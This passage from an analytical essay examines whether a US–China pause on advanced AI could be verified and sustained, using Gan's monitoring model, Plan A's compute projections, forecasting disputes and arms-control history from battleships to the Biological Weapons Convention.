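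Inspectors have to discover a breach within the response window, before the breach becomes decisive. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stood still. This is twice its original lag because about 81% of its progress had come from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

If inspectors make an average of m discoveries a month, their chance of making at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to be 32%, mw must be 0.383, so halving the window requires twice as much monitoring. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a joint pause and from a race.

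The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more of it and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
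| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even if neither has cheated.

A 32% chance of catching a breach is also a low standard. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. A rival that insisted on a 90% chance of catching a breach would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost 5.2 on the first day of the pause, far more than the pause is worth in this example.

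### What would change the date

Gan's results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| No change | Until month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | Until month 10.9 |
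| Computing power doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The countries have equal AI and chips, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Until month 12.4 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power | It cannot start |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe for a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same reduction to the risk in the example raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Governments then have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the benefit would disappear only if this raised the cost of monitoring by 27%.

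The figure for cheaper monitoring depends partly on the example's 36-month pause. From month 31.8, less time remains in the pause than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader would resume development before the follower could overtake it. In a longer pause, cheaper monitoring would probably keep cooperation worthwhile for a few more months.

The payoffs depend on the values Gan puts on national survival and control, and there is no evidence to base those values on. The example also assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause. A separate simulation of AI progress uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is disastrous in itself. In the simulation, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months would be overtaken but would still be the first to build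 AI better than top human experts.

Gan also tried using the simulated risks in the example, which give a race an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to restart one deters nobody. Safety research eventually lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If development at full speed carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that governments stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. So the threat of a renewed race can sustain a pause only if governments fear the race, but not so much that they would never restart it.

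The model includes the cost of inspections but not the harm from secrets they may reveal. If being inspected reduced each country's security by 0.5, a third of what it gains from cooperating, each would pay at most 1.0 for monitoring, and cooperation would end before month 6. The model also leaves out false alarms and the possibility that governments might buy chips faster to prepare for a race. However, it also omits repeated renewals, which could help because a government that cheated would lose future cooperation as well.

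### Could Plan A last 60 months?

Plan A's pause would last more than three times as long as cooperation in Gan's main example. But Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, much faster than in Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the plan's figures, which work out to growth of about 25% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040.

By 2035 the two countries' AI should also be nearly equal, because companies would have published their research. Under Gan's formula for equal rivals, cooperation could last about 22 months at Plan A's fastest growth rate and about 60 months at its slowest, assuming a 12-month lead is still decisive and the other inputs are unchanged. So Plan A's pause could last the full five years only if computing power grew as slowly as the plan allows.

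Gan also assumes that a cheating country can use all the chips it would normally use for research. If inspectors had accounted for 98.5% of its chips, a secret project would have only the other 1.5%. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so without new chips the secret project would need about eight years to match the first year of a normal project at full speed. The danger within a five-year pause would come mostly from cheating in declared data centres, or from a new algorithm that needed far fewer chips.

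Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, is more worried about the chips that would pile up before 2035. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. One that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even on Gan's square-root assumption, research would be about 100 times faster by 2040. Inspectors would then have days or hours to notice a breach, and governments would have to decide just as quickly how to respond.

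Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement breaks down. The United States would build its centres in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, so that an attack would not hit either homeland. Forethought doubts that a government would go through with such an attack. If the United States cheated, China would have to accept the loss of its own data centres, and eventually of much of both economies, over a danger that its leaders might no longer believe in.

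Forethought leans towards a different kind of pause, in which countries stop adding computing power and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model, the response window stops shrinking if the stock of chips stops growing. But new software leaks more easily than new hardware, so a hidden project would benefit more. Developers might also have to use AI whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Forethought would still start this way, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them.

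A pause that fails could also do harm. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that it could use up a country's lead and the political support for a better agreement, and that extra chips could make the next race faster. The essay still says a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

### Time to negotiate

Plan A assumes an agreement in 2029. From the first formal talks to signature, SALT I took two and a half years, START took nine and New START took one. If talks on a pause began in January 2027, they would finish around the end of that year at New START's pace, in mid-2029 at SALT I's and in early 2036 at START's. Even New START's pace might be too slow for the monitoring technology. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and they have promised a dialogue on AI, but neither has agreed to limit how capable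 its AI becomes. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI may also advance so far during long negotiations that the agreed terms no longer fit it.

If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, even its own plan may come too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was still the end of 2028.

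Other forecasters expect much more time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November. He also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

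The evidence doesn't settle this disagreement. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which may not be typical. The institute's panel answered in April and May, so its forecasts may already be out of date. But a government doesn't have to accept the shortest forecast to want a faster negotiation than START's. On Erdil's figures, talks that ended in 2036 would still end before the median date for full automation, but there would be a one-in-five chance that full automation came at least seven years before they ended.

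It is also uncertain how quickly AI would advance from roughly human level to well beyond it. Gan assumes 18 months from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that a similar step, from AI that can do most knowledge work to AI smarter than top human geniuses in most fields, will take less than four years. When Gan doubled the 18 months to 36, cooperation lasted until month 19.1 instead of 18.9. Slower progress would give diplomats more time to reach an agreement, but in Gan's model the agreement would last hardly any longer.

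Governments could remove one cause of delay by developing the monitoring hardware before they agree on what to limit. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while in Gan's example the leader has 12. Even 12 months is only about as long as New START took to negotiate, and its negotiators had decades of earlier treaties to build on.

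## What made restraint possible, and how long it took

States have usually taken about ten years or more to agree on a first limit for a new weapon. Limits that rivals could check took much longer, if states accepted them at all. States moved faster when the weapon added little to what their armies already had, or when rivals could check compliance from outside. Some military uses of AI meet one of these conditions, but hardly any meet both. The closest precedent, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start.

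| Weapon | First use or alarm | First agreement | First limit that rivals could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern battleships | 1906 | 1922 (16 years) | 1922, by spies and press reports (16 years) |
| Poison gas | 1915 | 1925 (10 years) | 1993, by inspectors (78 years) |
| Biological weapons | 1915 | 1925 (10 years) | None after 111 years |
| Cluster munitions | Second World War | 2008 (over 60 years) | None |
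| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1963 (18 years) | 1972, by satellite (27 years); 1987, by inspectors (42 years) |
| Automated nuclear launch | 1985 | 2024, non-binding (39 years) | None |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | 1995 (9 years) | None |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | 2019, non-binding (6 years) | None |

The first row starts with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that set off a naval race, and the third starts with German agents who infected Allied horses and mules during the First World War.

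Other starting dates would give very different results. The first agreement on gas, an 1899 ban on gas shells, came 16 years before the gas attack at Ypres and failed. The nuclear test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima but less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty on cluster munitions came more than 60 years after their first use but only two years after the 2006 war in Lebanon. The end dates are also debatable. Verified nuclear limits arguably began with the 1963 test ban, because each side could detect the tests it banned, although the treaty limited explosions and not the number of weapons.

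Most of the delay came before serious talks began. Formal negotiations took up only two and a half of the 27 years between Hiroshima and SALT I. NATO's founders signed their treaty just ten months after the Berlin blockade began, but they were on friendly terms and did not need Moscow's consent.

The three completed waits in the last column average about 40 years. That average is a poor guide to how long limits take, because five of the eight weapons still have no limit that rivals can reliably check, and some may never have one.

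### What a count of treaties can show

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues looked at a much larger set of cases, 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University. They sorted the agreements by how the parties oversaw them. Under the strictest, an independent body could confirm what governments reported. Under others, governments only reported on themselves or consulted one another. Nearly 40% had no oversight.

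The period when governments readily agreed to independent verification was also short. They made 17 new agreements that included it in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START, which has now expired. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust while both sides feel vulnerable, and that these conditions ended as hopes for good relations with Russia faded.

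The analysis came out of a two-day workshop, and its categories are loose. It lists SALT among the treaties with independent inspection, although each side used its own satellites to check compliance. Inspections also continued through the 2000s despite the lack of new agreements. American and Russian inspectors visited missile bases under START until 2009, and chemical weapons inspections never stopped.

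A bigger problem is that the database cannot include treaties that nobody signed. Suppose governments seek 100 agreements that need inspectors and 100 that don't, and conclude 20 of the first group and 60 of the second. Three quarters of the signed agreements will have no inspectors. It will look as if governments didn't care about inspection, even though disputes over it prevented most of the agreements that needed it. So the 40% figure describes only treaties that were successfully negotiated, and is weak evidence about the chances of concluding a new one.

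The idea of a window is also doubtful. An article in War on the Rocks that draws on a wider range of agreements finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. The weapons themselves are a better guide to which agreements are possible.

### Military value, horror and a clear rule

Lamberth and Scharre argue that states want to limit a weapon when its horror outweighs its military value. A weapon can be horrible because it causes needless suffering, harms civilians indiscriminately, or threatens stability or the political order. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but uniquely useful for deterring enemies. Nine countries keep them, while almost every country has renounced gas.

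Even states that want a limit can keep it only if the rule is clear, armies can obey it without accidents, and rivals can check it. It also helps if few countries need to agree. American and Soviet negotiators could write very complicated treaties partly because there were only two parties, and because the treaties governed what they built in peacetime. In war, simple bans have done better than complicated ones. A 1907 convention forbade the bombing of "undefended" towns, but the term meant little once bombers could get past most defences.

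Fear of retaliation then keeps the rule in force. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

These criteria suggest quite different prospects for different uses of AI:

| Use of AI | Military value | Horror | Clear rule? | Can rivals check it? | Who must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
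| Launching nuclear weapons | Low for a state whose forces can survive an attack | High | Yes | No | Nine countries |
| Drones that choose human targets | High | High | Fairly | Hardly | Dozens of countries |
| Software that recommends targets | High | Low | No | No | Dozens of countries |
| Training the most advanced models | Possibly enormous | Disputed | Yes, as a limit on computing | Partly | The United States and China first |

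The entries are judgements, and some could change quickly, so the criteria are better at explaining old agreements than at predicting which new weapons armies will be willing to give up. Gas now seems to have had little military value, but in 1915 German commanders hoped it would break the deadlock on the Western Front. States can also misjudge how horrific a weapon is. In 1899 they banned expanding bullets in war, but police forces now use them because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander.

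A ban on all military AI has no chance. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to asking nineteenth-century armies to fight without any industrial technology. But governments of that period tried to regulate particular industrial products, such as submarines and exploding bullets, and sometimes succeeded.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

An arms race leaves both sides poorer, and often no safer, so rivals should prefer a deal with enough inspectors to catch any cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom make such deals because inspectors who can see enough to prove compliance may also see how to defeat the country they are inspecting.

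The model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Compared with being caught, the deal is worth S to the first state and the new weapon would be worth g. Building the weapon costs k. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability q, and monitors notice it with probability d. If future gains are not discounted, the state does best to keep the deal when [q + d(1 − q)]S is at least qg − k.

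Suppose that S is 10, g is 40 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors need only a 22% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need a 63% chance. Suppose also that any monitoring with more than a 50% chance of noticing the effort would reveal so much that the other side would be tempted to attack. The two states can then limit the slower weapon but not the faster one, even if both states strongly want to.

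Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections carried no risk of spying, a deal would always be possible, even if cheating were very tempting. Enough inspectors would see the cheating as soon as it began, and the victim would be no worse off than in an open arms race.

After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, and American officials took this as a sign that he had something to hide. He had ended his main weapons programmes by 1996. But the office that had concealed them also ran his personal security, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to show that he had disarmed might also have helped his enemies kill him. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

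Even friendly governments can fear inspection. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its army and air force because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. Battleships were the exception because they took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them without inspections. Much later, the United States demanded that the INF Treaty let inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself.

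Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much the problem could matter, but not that it caused all those races. Hitler's Germany, for example, rearmed for reasons other than fear of inspections.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tested a related theory on 24 military technologies. They argued that control should be hardest when a technology's military version looks like its civilian one and both armies and businesses use it for many purposes. The similarity makes intrusive inspections necessary, and the widespread use makes them more dangerous. Five of the technologies had both problems, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. The only agreement they found on any of the five was the ban on biological weapons, which had serious verification problems.

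Technologies can move into this "dead zone" and out of it. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from military ones, and the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, spacecraft that could repair satellites could also wreck them. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the US Space Shuttle, and three rounds of talks failed. Long-range missiles moved out of the dead zone. They once shared launch pads with space rockets, but by the 1970s many stood in silos that no space programme needed, and the superpowers could limit them without inspectors.

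Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to stay in the dead zone, because the difference between civilian and military AI may lie deep in the code, and a government that revealed its code could expose many other systems. This is convincing for software inside weapons, but less so for the training of advanced models, which needs large data centres full of scarce chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places these data centres somewhere between missile silos and biological laboratories. Outsiders can find them, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

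Better technology may not remove the fear that verification will be used for spying. Daley notes that AI good enough to spot a forbidden training run in a stream of data could also use that data to work out a rival's research schedule, and that a government must worry about what future AI will find in records it hands over today. If the government shares less, opponents of the agreement at home and abroad can say that nobody can verify it and demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Daley suggests that both sides test monitoring tools together before they negotiate, and measure how much each tool leaks. Scientists did similar work for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

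### Biological weapons, a ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to build biological weapons, and by 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks. It gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban the weapons everywhere. Its draft also banned research on them and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

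Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Parties promised not to develop, make or keep biological weapons. American officials thought that Moscow would never accept inspectors, and the chief US negotiator later called the convention a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross, 2021).

A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme. It grew to include 40 to 50 research and production sites, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some plants stood ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. The weapons could not have reached most of the United States, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

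Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision partly to Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West and used the promise of new weapons to win support for genetic engineering. American agencies had also fed Moscow false reports that the United States was continuing its own programme. Leitenberg doubts that the reports influenced the decision, but there were no inspections to correct a Soviet leader who believed them.

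In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected this, but the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty offered no good way to settle the dispute. The West learned the scale of the programme only when a Soviet laboratory director defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had accepted inspectors at missile bases, kept denying that the programme existed. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to let outsiders visit its military laboratories, but talks on the visits had collapsed by 1996.

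Regular inspections would have made it harder to run dozens of sites, and plants too large for any plausible civilian purpose. Inspectors might still have missed parts of the programme, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax, and much of the work was housed in ordinary-looking institutes.

The ban gave other countries a reason not to start programmes, and no state is known to have used germs on a large scale in war since 1972. But it couldn't restrain a great power that wanted the weapons and could hide them. Talks on adding inspections broke down in 2001, partly over commercial secrets and the protection of defensive research. Governments are still discussing verification, and according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), their working group had five negotiating days left in September to finish its recommendations.

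A treaty on autonomous weapons could easily be violated in secret too, because a drone maker can hide its targeting software more easily than a laboratory can hide a fermenter. Training an advanced model would be harder to hide, because the largest AI projects still need thousands of advanced chips working together, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme could spread across dozens of modest sites.

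### Will AI take longer?

The strongest reason to expect a long wait is that a government can change a weapon's software once the inspectors have left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest devices that would report any such change, but an ordinary update just before a war might look like a breach. Another option is to write the permitted code into chips that nobody can alter, though armies would be reluctant to buy weapons they couldn't improve.

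Governments could also limit something easier to see than AI. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. The Cold War treaties similarly counted missiles regardless of what they carried. Such a ban would be much easier to verify, but it would take away a weapon that both sides in Ukraine depend on.

Controls on scarce advanced chips avoid some of these problems, but they work well only before a model is finished, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Finished models also spread, as when free equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals.

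Private companies develop most AI technology. Governments built nuclear weapons and could decide for themselves to limit them, whereas limits on AI would also affect businesses with over a billion customers. But the most advanced models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China, so two governments could bind nearly all of them, just as two governments once controlled most of the world's nuclear weapons. Drones don't have to come from so few companies or countries, so many more governments would need to sign a rule on them.

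Military value is a harder obstacle to restraint. Dodge and Hochberg argue that states are spending so heavily on AI because it could greatly increase their power. If they are right, AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to gas on Lamberth and Scharre's scale, and states will accept limits on how they use it long before they give it up.

There has also been no AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that even for nuclear weapons, the alarm that drove Cold War negotiators becomes harder to recreate the longer countries keep the weapons without using them. The strike on the school in Minab might have caused such alarm if AI's part in it were clearer. But a shock might not help much, since the Cuban missile crisis led to a Soviet build-up as well as a hotline and a test ban.

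Diplomats already have forums for discussing military AI, and existing treaties can make new ones easier to reach, as the landmine ban did for the ban on cluster munitions. But having a forum is not enough, since the Geneva talks have lasted longer than it took to ban blinding lasers.

Lamberth and Scharre advise starting with agreements that require countries to give up little. They propose one on autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. It would set out how an armed robot ship should behave near another country's vessels, whatever software it ran. Vaynman and Volpe also favour rules about behaviour, because the other side can see a breach without inspecting anything. But it sees the breach only when it happens, which is tolerable if a robot ship comes too close but not if a machine launches a nuclear missile.

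### Agreeing before the weapon arrives

States have sometimes banned things before anyone depended on them, such as nuclear weapons on the seabed and military bases on the Moon. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, want to do the same with AI. They use "anticipatory arms control" to mean restraint that begins before a technology has taken a military form that is hard to restrict. They think AI companies must take part, because a company's decision to release a model can change the risk of nuclear or biological attack faster than governments can write rules.

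In April 2026 their research centre brought more than 100 people from governments, laboratories, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California. The organisers then published seven principles. One would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, and another would forbid using AI in attacks on nuclear and biological facilities. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed further meetings, and the next is due in April 2027.

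This is a sensible way to bring together people who seldom meet, and it need not wait for governments to agree. At the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft text. But most of the principles are so general that it would be hard to tell when someone had broken them. An engineer told that "AI must protect human survival" would have little idea what to build or leave out. The older bans also covered things that few armies wanted, such as bases on the Moon, whereas armies are already buying AI.

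The choice of Asilomar recalls a conference there in February 1975, when biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering after pausing some of their experiments. The biologists acted early, but the Soviet Union was by then developing weapons with the same techniques, and their rules did nothing to stop it. Similarly, promises by AI companies could keep a dangerous model off the market but would not bind a government that built one in secret.
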